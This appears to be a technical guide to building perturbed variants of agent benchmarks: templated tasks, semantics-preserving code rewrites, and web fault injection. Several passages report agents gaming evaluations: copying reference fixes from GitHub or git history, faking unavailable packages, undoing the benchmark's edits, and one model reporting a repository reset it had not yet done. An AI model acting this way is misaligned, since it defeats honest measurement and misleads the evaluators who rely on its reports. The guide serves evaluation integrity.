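*VerifierBench* (2026), a test of automatically written graders, provides a good list of cases for the execution step. The grader should accept the reference solution and correct solutions that use a different method. It should reject the untouched starting state, partial solutions, near misses and attempts to fake success. For the lamp, a near miss would be adding the second-cheapest model.

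The model that makes an edit should not also review it. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) had one model rebuild real websites and check its own work, then had a separate verifier inspect the sites. The self-check passed in 219 of 229 pairs of reports, but the verifier found real discrepancies in 39 pairs, so at least 29 of those had passed the self-check. Some faults may have appeared between the two checks, because the researchers can confirm that both reports concern exactly the same version of a site in only one case. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) also takes its writer and verifier from different companies, Google and Anthropic, to make it less likely that both miss the same errors.

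Another way to check a task is to have an agent attempt it with help. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, generate new customer-service tasks for τ²-Bench's domains. Their verifier agent receives the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some arguments missing, and a task passes if the agent can finish it. They tested this check on existing tasks that people had judged sound or faulty. In the retail domain, 97% of the tasks that passed were sound, and 83% of the sound tasks passed.

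Those figures make the check look better than it is, because only 9 of the 86 retail tasks were faulty. The percentages imply that 64 sound tasks and 2 faulty ones passed, so the check missed about a fifth of the faulty tasks. If half of a model's new tasks were faulty, about one in five of those that passed would be faulty too. Nine faulty tasks are too few for a precise estimate, so a builder should test such a check on a set with many known faults before relying on it.

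### Comparing and combining the generators

| | Templates | Rule-based programs | Language-model pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Many values, one task structure | Many places to edit, but only foreseen types of change | Widest range of wording and situations, with a tendency to repeat |
| Cost | Slow to write, then almost free | Slow to write, then one test run per variant | Quick to start, then model calls and review for each variant |
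| Reproducibility | Good with the code and seed | Good with the code and seed | Poor unless the builder saves the output |
| Risk of changing the task | Impossible, ambiguous or already solved values | A missed dependency | Highest, since meaning can shift unnoticed |
| Ease of learning the pattern | Easiest, since the wording and procedure recur | Moderate, since a model can learn to recognise or undo an edit | Harder, though a recurring style can reveal variants |

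Model calls are cheap compared with skilled labour. Keren and colleagues spent about $2.50 per task on writing, hardening and checking. Paying people to inspect the models' output is likely to cost more.

Anyone can use a public template generator to produce unlimited training tasks, and Rawles and colleagues list reinforcement learning among AndroidWorld's uses. Keeping the evaluation seeds secret then offers little protection, because a model can learn the procedure without seeing those exact values, so keeping some templates secret protects more.

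Mixing generators makes sense because they have different strengths. Rules and templates suit anything that must be exact, such as prices, database records, tool code and expected answers. Language models suit text that should sound human. In the shopping task, a program would pick the product, price table and theme and compute the answer. A model would then reword the request, for instance as "My desk lamp broke. Could you put the cheapest new one in my cart? Forty dollars is my limit." Because the model doesn't change the expected outcome, its mistakes can only be in the wording, and the reviewer only has to check a few sentences.

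Mixing makes a score drop harder to explain because the prices and the wording change together. A builder who needs to know the cause should also run each change on its own.

### Faults of model-written variants

Models can drop or change constraints when they paraphrase. "No more than $40" may become "something cheap", which removes the limit, or "under $40", which excludes a lamp that costs exactly $40. A reviewer who reads only for general meaning will probably accept both. It is safer to store the constraints as a list (desk lamp, cheapest, at most $40, in the cart) and check the new text against each item. A program can also search the price tables for items at exactly $40, where the change to "under $40" would change the answer.

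Leaked hints make a task easier. A model that has seen the solution may write "the Brix lamp should be the cheapest" in the request, so the agent no longer has to compare prices. The risk is greatest when the model works backwards from a solution, as in the method of Keren and colleagues. In that method, the first drafts deliberately spell out every step for the simulated customer, and a later stage rewrites them to be less clear. Searching the request for the stored answer catches the most obvious leaks. A reviewer has to check for others, such as a request that lists the steps in the right order.

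Models also repeat themselves when left to choose freely. Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 sequences of airline tool calls, and only 56 were distinct, compared with 68 out of 100 from their own sampling program. When Li and colleagues removed the graph from ProEvolve, the model wrote about twice as many new tools, but only 39% were unique, compared with 65% with the graph. In both cases, a larger share of the output was distinct when a program controlled the structure. Wording can be uniform too. If the variants all share a polished style that the source tasks lack, a drop in score may partly reflect the style. A fairer baseline is the score on source tasks that the same model has paraphrased without making any other edits.

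Results may be biased when the model that generates the variants is also evaluated on them. It may handle its own phrasing better, and if it also checks the tasks, the suite excludes those it cannot solve. The evidence for this advantage is mixed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which chose the edits for Xu and colleagues, lost only 4.4% of its score on APEX-Agents, where the average loss was 21.8%. On Toolathlon it lost 24.7%, close to the average of 26.4%. Gemini-3-Flash wrote and checked the first drafts for Keren and colleagues, and its airline score still fell by 53% or 32%, depending on which model simulated the customer.

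Neither result rules out bias, because there is no matching set of edits by another model for comparison. But the choice of generating model clearly affects the size of the drop. When Keren and colleagues had Gemini 3 make the tasks harder, two agents' success rates were 36–55% lower than on the first drafts, compared with 16–37% lower when GPT-5.2 made the changes. A builder can split the work between models from at least two companies and report each agent's results separately for each generator. If only one model is available to generate variants, the builder should leave it out of the ranking.

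### What to record

A random seed is not enough to rebuild a variant. If someone adds an eleventh product to the list, the same seed may pick a kettle where it used to pick a lamp. For model-written text, the provider may update or withdraw the model, and even an unchanged model may answer differently the next time. The builder should therefore save the finished variant as well as the recipe for it. A record for one lamp variant might look like this:

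| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source task | Cart task 17, benchmark release 1.2 |
| Environment | Identifier of the saved shop image, with its clock setting |
| Generator version | Code commit 8f3c2a1 |
| Random seed and values drawn | 4182: desk lamp, price table 2, dark theme |
| Writing model | Name, version, settings and full prompt |
| Finished files | The reworded request and a checksum for every changed file |
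| Expected outcome | Arlo in the cart, with the version of the program that computed it |
| Checks passed | Within budget, no tie, not already solved, known solution accepted, empty run rejected, all constraints present |
| Reviewer | Name and version of the model, or the person's initials |
| Rejected attempts | Two, one for a missing budget and one for naming the lamp |

Rejected attempts are worth keeping because they show how often the generator fails and at which check. If a model needs ten attempts for most tasks, the quality of the suite depends heavily on the checks, and any fault they tend to miss is probably common in the finished suite.

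## Rewriting a code repository without changing its behaviour

Code suits rule-based editing because a repository's own tests can show whether a rewrite broke anything. Before making variants, the builder has to make sure that the source tasks are sound and that the agent can't look up the fix.

### Repairing the source tasks first

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired 391 and retired 89, 480 in total, or 66%. In 247 of these, the main problem was the grading software or the container it ran in, and in 141 the tests required something the instructions never stated. One task, for example, asked agents to list macOS applications. The instructions said to use an app's folder name when its own name was unreadable, so agents returned "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Once the instructions mentioned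 removing the suffix, five systems solved the task, which no agent had solved before.

Such faults distort a comparison between a task and its variants. If the tests check how the reference fix is written, they may reject a correct fix that follows the style of the altered code.

Dan and colleagues also checked the repairs. For each edited instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new text alone, and they kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The whole review took 23 engineers 404 hours. Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. A score that high makes it hard to rank the best models, but it is useful for perturbation, because almost every failure on a variant would be on a task the model had solved in its original form. Some of those successes may come from memorization, since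 the fixes are older than the models.

### Removing the fix from the repository

A task starts from the code as it stood before the fix, but the agent's copy often includes later versions. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes containers whose main branch is thousands of Git commits (saved changes) ahead of the code the agent starts from. The agent can locate the fix with a single command, `git log --all`, even without a network connection. SWE-bench Verified's containers no longer include this later history, but SWE-Bench Pro's original containers do.

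*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured the effect of removing later commits, using only 300 non-Python tasks from SWE-bench-Multilingual. None of eight models scored higher after the removal. Opus 4.7 lost the most, at 8.0 points, while Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that the leak raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9 points. Both the 8.0-point and 6.9-point effects are larger than any drop that Mahmud and colleagues measured from rewriting code, so a leak in only the original or only the rewritten repository could hide or imitate the effect of the edits.

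Disconnecting the repository from GitHub leaves its commits in the container, so the cleanup in *Arctic-SWE* also deletes every branch and tag and makes git erase the commits that nothing points to any more. The older history remains, and it can contain the answer when a bug has come back after an earlier repair. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the history of a Go package, found a commit with the same change as the official fix, and copied it almost line for line. The benchmark's standard setup prevents this by deleting the history and starting a new one with a single commit.

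Putting the repository in a single commit also hides the builder's edits, as long as the builder makes them before committing. The canonical version needs a single commit too, or the two conditions will differ in commit history as well as code.

Agents can also get the fix over the network. Before Dan and colleagues blocked network access, one frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed only 237 of them. Their agents can now reach only the server that runs the model. Some agents then made fake versions of software packages that they could not download, so the evaluators apply each agent's changes to a clean copy of the repository and grade that copy. For a variant, the clean copy must contain the rewritten code, because changes to rewritten lines won't apply to the original.

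### Fourteen transformations

Mahmud and colleagues give the fullest account of how to rewrite the code. For each of their 14 Python transformations, they specify when the rewriting program leaves a piece of code unchanged.

| Transformation | What it does | An important safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| If-else switcher | Negates a condition and swaps its two branches | Needs a plain `else`, not an `elif` |
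| Condition splitter | Turns `if A and B` into two nested `if` statements | Copies any `else` to both levels |
| Comparison swapper | Turns `a > b` into `b < a` | Skips chains such as `a < b < c` |
| Operand permuter | Turns `a + b` into `b + a` | Needs types for which order is irrelevant |
| For-loop rewriter | Replaces a `for` loop with `while True` and explicit `next()` calls | Needs `iter` and `next` to have their usual meaning |
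| Local variable renamer | Replaces a name with a synonym | Skips parameters and names assigned more than once |
| While-loop unroller | Copies the loop's body once before the loop | Skips loops that have an `else` |
| Double negation | Turns `if x` into `if not not (x)` | Skips conditions that already start with `not` |
| If-true wrapper | Puts a block inside a condition that always holds | Takes only blocks of 5 to 100 lines |
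| Try-except wrapper | Catches any ordinary error and raises it again | Needs `Exception` to have its usual meaning |
| Dead code | Adds a block that never runs | Keeps a function's documentation text first |
| Dead string | Assigns text from the issue to an unused variable | Skips functions that inspect their own variables |
| Dead method | Adds a method that does nothing, named after one in the issue | Skips classes that control their own attributes |
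| String splitter | Turns `"parcel"` into `"par" + "cel"` | Skips type annotations and formatted strings |

Here is an invented function before any edits:

```python
def shipping_label(weight, limit):
    if weight > limit:
        label = "freight"
    else:
        label = "parcel"
    return label
```

The if-else switcher, the comparison swapper and the string splitter could turn it into this:

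```python
def shipping_label(weight, limit):
    if not (limit < weight):
        label = "par" + "cel"
    else:
        label = "freight"
    return label
```

For ordinary numbers, both versions return the same label. But an agent that searches the second version for "parcel" finds nothing.

### Why a safe edit can break a repository

A builder can see everything that an edit to a short function affects, but an edit to a repository may affect code in another file. Mahmud and colleagues describe three ways this causes problems.

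A rewrite can change a program's behaviour if the code redefines a built-in name. For example, the for-loop rewriter inserts calls to Python's built-in `next`, but if a module defines its own function called `next`, the new loop would call that function instead.

Python code also rarely includes type declarations. Swapping the operands of `a + b` is harmless for numbers, but it changes the result of `"ab" + "cd"` from `"abcd"` to `"cdab"`. The operand permuter therefore uses a tool that infers types, and makes no change if the tool can't determine them.

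Some programs inspect their own structure, so adding unused code can change their behaviour. For example, a function may save all its local variables to a file, so an unused variable adds an entry. Some classes treat every attribute as a field or an option, so even an uncalled method can change what the class does.

Unsafe edits are rare, but one variant can contain thousands of edits. If one edit in 10,000 is unsafe and each variant has 3,000 edits, about 26% of variants would contain at least one unsafe edit. The program therefore skips any site where it can't establish that the edit is safe.

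The rules cover only Python. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) presents CodeCocoon, a tool that makes similar changes to names and control flow in Java code.

### A small language for sampling variants

Mahmud and colleagues wrote VDL (Variant Distribution Language), a small programming language for generators, to combine the transformations. A VDL program can make random choices, loop over files, and apply transformations to source code. It has no command for editing test files or changing code in any other way. So if each of the 14 transformations preserves behaviour, every VDL program does too, and a builder who writes a new generator doesn't have to prove separately that it is safe.

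The generator in their experiments makes each variant as follows:

1. It draws three of the 14 transformations.
2. For each one, it draws a probability between 0 and 1.
3. It selects every file that the reference fix changes, and each other source file with that probability.
4. In each selected file, it rewrites 70% of the places where the transformation applies, rounded up.

In a repository with 400 source files and a drawn probability of 0.25, a transformation would apply to about 100 files. A file with ten suitable loops would have seven rewritten, and a file with three or fewer would have all of them rewritten because of the rounding.

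The dead-string and dead-method transformations work differently because they plant words from the issue as decoys. The model under evaluation first lists the method names and quoted strings in the issue text. The generator picks up to five of these and makes a separate pass for each. Each pass changes at most ten files, which keeps agents from noticing, but five passes can still put decoys in around 50 files. About 40% of all draws include at least one of these two transformations.

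Because each model chooses its own keywords, different models receive slightly different variants. Extracting the keywords once and using them for every model would make a ranking fairer. Mahmud and colleagues also did not fix a random seed, so anyone repeating the study has to draw new variants.

### Checking that behaviour stayed the same

Mahmud and colleagues first tested each transformation alone, everywhere it applied, in three Python projects: SymPy (symbolic mathematics), sqlfluff (SQL checking) and xarray (a data library). All 42,971 of the projects' tests gave the same result under all 14 transformations. Before giving each finished variant to an agent, they ran the task's own tests and kept the variant only if the tests for the bug still failed and the tests for other functions still passed.

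Both checks depend on how much the tests cover. For example, the comparison swapper, as described, does not check types. Python normally evaluates `a > b` with a method of `a`, and `b < a` with a method of `b`. If a project defines these methods inconsistently, the swap could change its behaviour, and its tests might still pass.

Benchmark tasks often come with weak tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 fixes that had passed the original ones. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the fixes, or 19.78%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. In one task, a correct fix had to convert a database password to text, but the original tests used only passwords that were already text. Tests with gaps like this can also miss a faulty rewrite, so a builder should run the project's full test suite on each variant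 where time allows.

It is also worth checking that a correct fix still passes on the variant. The reference fix often won't apply directly, because the generator has rewritten the lines around it. A builder could instead apply the same rewriting rules to the repaired repository and run all the tests on the result. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, used a simpler check, which was possible because they wrote new tasks for pairs of tidy and messy repositories. They required their reference solution to pass the hidden tests in both repositories of a pair, and the untouched code to fail them.

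### How far scores fell

Mahmud and colleagues used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro, all of which Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved once. They tested Opus and three other models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode adds tools for searching and editing and lets the model delegate work to sub-agents.

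Each of the eight agents attempted each of the 54 original tasks 20 times and 20 variants of each task once, for a total of 17,280 runs. The baseline uses only these new attempts, so lucky first successes by Opus don't inflate it.

For a fixed number of runs, using a new variant for each run gives the most precise estimate of the average success rate on a task. The variance of that estimate is σ²/N + ν/R, where N is the number of variants, R is the total number of runs, σ² is the variance in success rate between variants, and ν is the average variance between runs on the same variant. Suppose the average success rate is 70% and the rates for individual variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. Twenty variants run once each would give a standard error of about 10 points, while five variants run four times each would give about 13.

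The table shows the averages over the four models.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Success on original tasks | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.05% | 1.25 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.65 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.35% | 1.88 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.33% | 3.65 points |

The average drop across all 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark is 2.1 points. Scores fell in 13 of the 16, and 6 of those drops were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the edits very likely lower scores somewhat. But the intervals are approximate and may be slightly too narrow. A stricter method that holds for any sample size gives a margin of 7 to 8 points, which is larger than any drop in the study.

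The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-Bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks account for about two-thirds of it, and without them the average drop would be roughly 2.5 points. One of the three comes from element-web, a chat application written mostly in TypeScript. The transformations change only Python files, so they probably never touched the code that needed repair. The drop on this task is therefore more likely due to chance or some indirect effect than to difficulty reading the rewritten code.

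Results for single tasks are generally too noisy to interpret. Of the 432 pairings of a task with an agent, only 14 showed a significant change in either direction, which is no more than chance would produce. The overall direction is clearer, with 142 estimates showing a drop and 80 showing a gain.

Mahmud and colleagues also found no ranking of models by robustness that held across scaffolds and benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent, the smallest drop of the four models, and 5.2 with OpenCode, the largest. Opus lost 1.8 points with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified, but 6.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. They conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and codebase. That may be right, but each average drop has a standard error of up to 2 or 3 points, so some of the changes in ranking are probably noise. Either way, a developer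 can't rely on a model's result in one scaffold to judge how robust it will be in another.

### Higher costs for the same result

The variants raised cost more consistently than they lowered success rates. In successful runs, the variants cost more than the originals in all eight combinations on SWE-bench Verified, by up to 23.0%. The number of steps rose by at most 9.9%. On SWE-Bench Pro, cost rose with OpenCode but hardly changed with mini-SWE agent.

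Agents mostly spent more on each step because they read more text. Some of this is unavoidable, since several transformations make files longer. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus with mini-SWE agent instead took about 20% fewer steps but wrote more than twice as much in each, and its total cost rose by 4.0%. Judged by step count alone, the variants would have seemed easier for it.

### How agents responded to the edits

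Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs closely. They chose most of these runs because the results were unusual or there were signs that the edits had mattered, so the runs show what can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

Some agents undid the edits. MiniMax, working on the web browser qutebrowser, found them in the latest commit and restored the earlier version before writing its fix. Runs like this measure performance on the original code, so including them understates the average drop in performance. On the plotting library Matplotlib, Qwen reported several times that it had reset the repository before it did so.

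Other agents followed the decoys. On Openlibrary, a library catalogue, Opus searched for a word from the issue and was misled by several unused variables containing it. In another qutebrowser run, Opus worked out what the always-true conditions meant and simplified them as part of its fix, which made the fix longer and more likely to break something.

A third kind of failure came from mistaking the strange code for the cause of an error. While Kimi was repairing the testing tool pytest, a test failed in code that contained a split string. Kimi attributed the failure to the split, although Python joins the pieces into exactly the original text, and submitted its own faulty fix unchanged.

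One set of failures had more to do with the source task, an issue from the forum software NodeBB. The issue required a change that breaks an existing test, but also prohibited altering any tests. Three models kept switching between the two requirements. Results on this task varied widely, which adds noise to any comparison. A review like the one by Dan and colleagues should catch such contradictions before anyone makes variants.

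### Edits that stop looking like real code

Mahmud and colleagues class six of their transformations as changes a developer might make: switching branches, splitting conditions, swapping comparisons, permuting operands, renaming local variables, and rewriting `for` loops. The first four usually produce code that could pass a review. Renaming does too when the tool finds a good synonym, but otherwise the new name is five random letters.

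The `for` loop is harder to defend. A loop that saves each row of a table takes two lines in normal Python:

```python
for row in rows:
    save(row)
```

The rewritten loop looks roughly like this:

```python
rows_iter_qzk = iter(rows)
while True:
    try:
        row = next(rows_iter_qzk)
    except StopIteration:
        break
    save(row)
```

It works, but few Python programmers would write it, and hardly any would do so in 100 files.

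The other eight transformations are stress tests. Double negations, split words and conditions that always hold are typical of deliberately obscured code, and some agents recognised them as obfuscation. Real projects contain dead code, but it rarely appears in ten files at once with words from a bug report.

The reported drops therefore combine the effects of ordinary restructuring and deliberate obstacles. Mahmud and colleagues describe a generator limited to the six refactorings but have not run it. A builder who wants to predict performance on normal codebases should start with that generator, preferably without the loop rewriter, and report the stress tests separately.

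Trivedi and Schmitt took a more realistic approach. For three of their six pairs, coding agents turned tidy repositories into what they might have become without code review, with duplicated logic, oversized functions and leftover code. For the other three, agents cleaned up messy repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version. It passed practically the same share of hidden tests on the cleaner code (91.3%) as on the messier code (92.1%). On the cleaner code, it used 7–8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Mahmud and colleagues also found a clearer effect on effort than on success, although the share of tests passed is a more forgiving measure than the share of tasks completed.

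### Other estimates of the effect

Chen and colleagues found drops of 0.8 to 3.4 points for reordering and rewriting code, similar in size to those Mahmud and colleagues measured. To reorder code, Chen and colleagues used a program that works out which definitions must come before others for Python to load a file, then picks a random order that meets those constraints. To rewrite it, they had a language model change the form of the code around the bug, and kept only results that left the bug in place and broke none of the task's other tests.

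*AgentXploit* (2026) tests whether an agent can find security flaws in other agents' code. It renamed functions, classes and variables, removed comments and moved the relevant file in 20 repositories. Success fell from 71.7% to 68.3% across 60 pairs of runs. The agent succeeded only before the changes in four pairs and only after them in two. This net difference of two runs is compatible with the changes having no effect.

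*RepoMirage* (2026) reports a much larger drop of 17.0 points. Its three kinds of edit lowered the average score of eight models on SWE-bench Verified from 66.80% to 49.78%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 16% of its original score and GPT-4.1 lost 53%.

However, these edits were meant to make the agent gather more information. They remove clues near the bug, and agents opened 13.24 files on average, up from 4.77. The correct fix may behave the same as before, but finding it takes more work. The 17-point drop therefore doesn't contradict the smaller figures, which come mostly from edits that leave the necessary information where it was. A builder whose variants produce a drop this large should check whether agents now have to read more files to understand the bug.

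## Changing layout, content and page behaviour in web benchmarks

Unlike a code repository, a benchmark website usually has no test suite, only a grader for each task. The builder therefore has to work out which parts of the site the graders read before changing the site.

### Four places to make an edit

Before an agent sees a web page, the server takes records from its database, the front end (the site's templates, styles and scripts) turns them into a page, the network carries the page to the browser, and the browser builds a tree of elements from it. A builder can intervene at any of these stages.

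| Place | Example | What the builder needs | Graders it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's data | New prices or orders | Access to the database and a way to recompute answers | Stored answers and database checks |
| Front-end theme | A redesigned shop | A second front end that works with the same data | Checks that look for text in a named element or compare page addresses |
| Page structure | Renamed elements, a pop-up | A script that edits each page in the browser | Checks that read the edited page |
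| Network traffic | A slow or failed page load | A proxy between the agent and the site | Any check whose own requests pass through the proxy |

Data edits can make stored answers wrong, and they can also expose weaknesses in loose text matching. If a grader checks only whether the expected text appears somewhere in the agent's reply, a reply of "$138" passes when the new answer is "38". *WebArena Verified*, an audit of every WebArena task, replaces this matching with comparisons suited to each type of value. For tasks that change something on the site, it checks the server's stored state. That check doesn't depend on how the page looks, so the audited version is a better starting point for layout variants than the original. WebArena's intent templates change the values in the request but not the site.

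Some newer environments, such as OpenApps, make the theme a configuration option, but most sites have only one front end. A builder can get a second front end by using another version of the site's software. In SkillShift-Bench, Chen and colleagues paired GitLab 12.0.0 with 16.0.6, and the shop software Magento 1.9.3 with 2.4.6. They moved GitLab's data along its official upgrade path, through the intermediate releases. For Magento, they set up both versions from one shared description of the store. Their third site, WordPress, was much easier because two themes can display the same database. Menus and page addresses also change between versions, so a grader that checks the address of the final page needs the new address.

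A script can edit the structure of each page after it loads, without access to the server, but it must repeat the edit on elements that the site adds later. The site's own styles and scripts often find elements by their `id` or `class`, so renaming these carelessly can disable a button and make the task impossible.

### WAREX and its fault-free control

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) changes only the network traffic, without changing the code of any benchmark or agent. WAREX is a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent's browser and the website and can alter them on the way. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy keeps one encrypted connection to the browser and another to the site, and the agent's machine has to trust the proxy's certificate. Directing an agent's traffic through the proxy takes one or two settings. A configuration file specifies which fault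 to inject and when, for example on the first load of a certain page, on every third load, or at random a fixed number of times.

Kara and colleagues tested three faults. A network error delays a page by ten seconds and then shows an error page. A server error returns the common code 500. A JavaScript fault delays the site's scripts by ten seconds, so that some buttons are missing or do nothing. In the first two cases, a person would refresh the page.

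The experiments used 660 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site, and all 112 tasks in REAL, which imitates popular sites such as Amazon and Uber. They also used 643 tasks from WebVoyager, which runs on live websites. Each benchmark had its own scaffold, and all the main runs used GPT-4o.

A run with an injected fault differs from an ordinary run in both the fault and the proxy. The proxy lengthened runs by about 10%, and a rejected certificate or an expired time limit could make a task fail without any injected fault. Kara and colleagues therefore ran every benchmark without the proxy, with the proxy but no faults, and with each fault. The proxy alone did not lower success, so the drops in the faulted runs come from the faults. A builder who edits pages with a script can use the same control by loading the script with its edits switched off.

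| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Server error, agent told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |
| Network error, agent told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, agents mostly gave up. They averaged 3.2 steps after a network error, compared with 12.6 without faults, and often reported that the task was impossible. A short instruction to refresh the page recovered some of the loss on WebArena and nearly all of it on WebVoyager, so much of the drop came from agents not refreshing unless told to. The instruction didn't help with network errors on REAL, where the difference between 4.5% and 3.6% is a single task. The size of the WebVoyager recovery from server errors is uncertain, since the paper's text gives a gain of 0.25% while its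 table implies 11 points.

The effect of the JavaScript fault depended less on the model. Delays of more than five seconds hurt the two agents that control the browser through Playwright. The WebVoyager agent, which uses Selenium, got worse only when delays exceeded 30 seconds. A builder who injects delays should report the browser tool and its time limits, because readers may otherwise attribute differences caused by the tool to the model.

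Faults can also interfere with grading. If a proxy replaces the server's response to an order with an error, the server may already have recorded the order. An agent that reasonably tries again then places a second order, and a grader that expects only one fails the run. To avoid this, the proxy can inject faults only into requests that read data, or stop a request before it reaches the server. The proxy should also be inactive during setup and grading. Chen and colleagues use start and end signals to limit their injected pop-ups to the agent's run.

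Kara and colleagues also used WAREX to show a pop-up that promised free bitcoin and led to another website. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of the 112 REAL tasks. The researchers preferred an agent to stop and report the task as infeasible. This changes the task's correct outcome, so the pop-up is a security test rather than a perturbed variant.

The GPT-4o results are now out of date. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 42.7% success rate on the full WebArena for an agent built on a model with only 7 billion parameters, more than three times the fault-free WebArena score in the table. Models can also learn to recover from faults. In the journal version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on runs that recover from injected faults, and its recovery rate rose by a relative 88.9%. The method is still useful, but measuring how fragile current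 agents are requires running it again.

### TimeWarp's six interface eras

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) applies the front-end approach on a larger scale. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six front ends modelled on different eras of web design. The shop's backend comes from WebShop, an earlier benchmark with about 1.18 million Amazon products. All six versions of a site use the same records, so the 231 goals and their answers stay the same in every version, which gives 1,386 tasks in total.

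The grading of shop orders is a good model for other builders. After a purchase, the site calculates a confirmation code from the product and the chosen options, and the agent has to report the code. The grader checks only the agent's message, so redesigning the page can't break the grading.

Ishmam and Marino considered modifying WebArena, but its encyclopedia alone takes up 89 GB, and six copies would need about half a terabyte, so they built lighter sites. They estimate that each site took about six times as much work as one in an ordinary benchmark. They based the designs on archived pages and checked that features such as layouts that adapt to small screens appear at the right point in the sequence of versions. Shop pages with the same content average between 4.4 and 34.7 interactive elements, depending on the version.

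Version 1 is the oldest design and version 5 the most modern. Version 6 is a plain design from no particular era. The scores below are percentages of goals completed. "Labelled screenshots" are images of the page with a number on each element the agent can use.

| Agent and input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
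| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, labelled screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, accessibility tree, no extra training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| The same, trained on v1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| The same, trained on v5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| The same, trained on v1 to v5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

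People completed 97.1% of the goals in every version. The first three rows come from the same model, so general ability can't explain why its scores vary by 18.8 points with labelled screenshots but by only 7.4 or 8.1 points with text. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a redesign changes the picture more than the underlying code. Another likely reason is that a screenshot shows only part of a long page. The oldest encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom, so an agent that relies on the picture has to scroll to find it.

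Even the smaller ranges overstate the effect of the design. After setting aside the training tasks, Ishmam and Marino had 103 goals per version and ran each one three times. If an agent had the same 22% chance of success on every run, the gap between its success rates on the best and worst of the six versions would still average about 6 points. The design's era may therefore have had almost no effect on the text-based agents. The range of 18.8 points is much too large to be due to chance.

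The fine-tuned agents learned by imitating successful runs of a stronger model. Training on the oldest version barely improved success on that version and reduced it on later ones. On version 5, success fell to 9.7%, about half the rate of the model without fine-tuning. These agents had overfitted to one way of using a site rather than memorized answers, since the test goals differed from the training goals. Training on five versions produced 29.7% success on version 6, which the agent had never seen. Ishmam and Marino attribute this to variety, but five versions also supply about five times as many training runs. A comparison with the same number of runs from a single version would show how much the variety contributes.

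TimeWarp's versions differ in more than appearance. The old encyclopedia search accepts only exact titles, while later ones suggest matches as the agent types. The modern news site hides its search box behind an icon, and the modern shop has pop-up advertisements. These differences are realistic, but they make it impossible to tell which feature caused a drop in performance between two versions. The tested models are also small and solve fewer than half of the goals, so the results are a poor guide to how the strongest agents would perform after a redesign.

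### StressWeb and the silent double click

*StressWeb* changes only one thing at a time. Its ten websites, which include a shop, an email service and a cloud file manager, were generated by agents and then checked by hand. Each of the 149 tasks runs in a clean setting and six altered ones. The results allow a comparison between kinds of edit, but because the sites are new, they don't show how scores on an established benchmark would change. Scores are the percentage of checkpoints passed, so a run can earn partial credit.

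| Setting | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average of eight models | Steps taken by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.0 | 53.9 | 7.0 |
| Redundant and disguised page structure | 51.5 | 49.9 | 7.0 |
| Distorted layout | 41.6 | 45.8 | 7.0 |
| Actions fail at random | 47.7 | 46.2 | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups | 42.3 | 43.0 | 9.7 |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 39.0 | 31.3 | 7.8 |
| Double click needed, without a notice | 28.9 | 26.2 | 7.7 |

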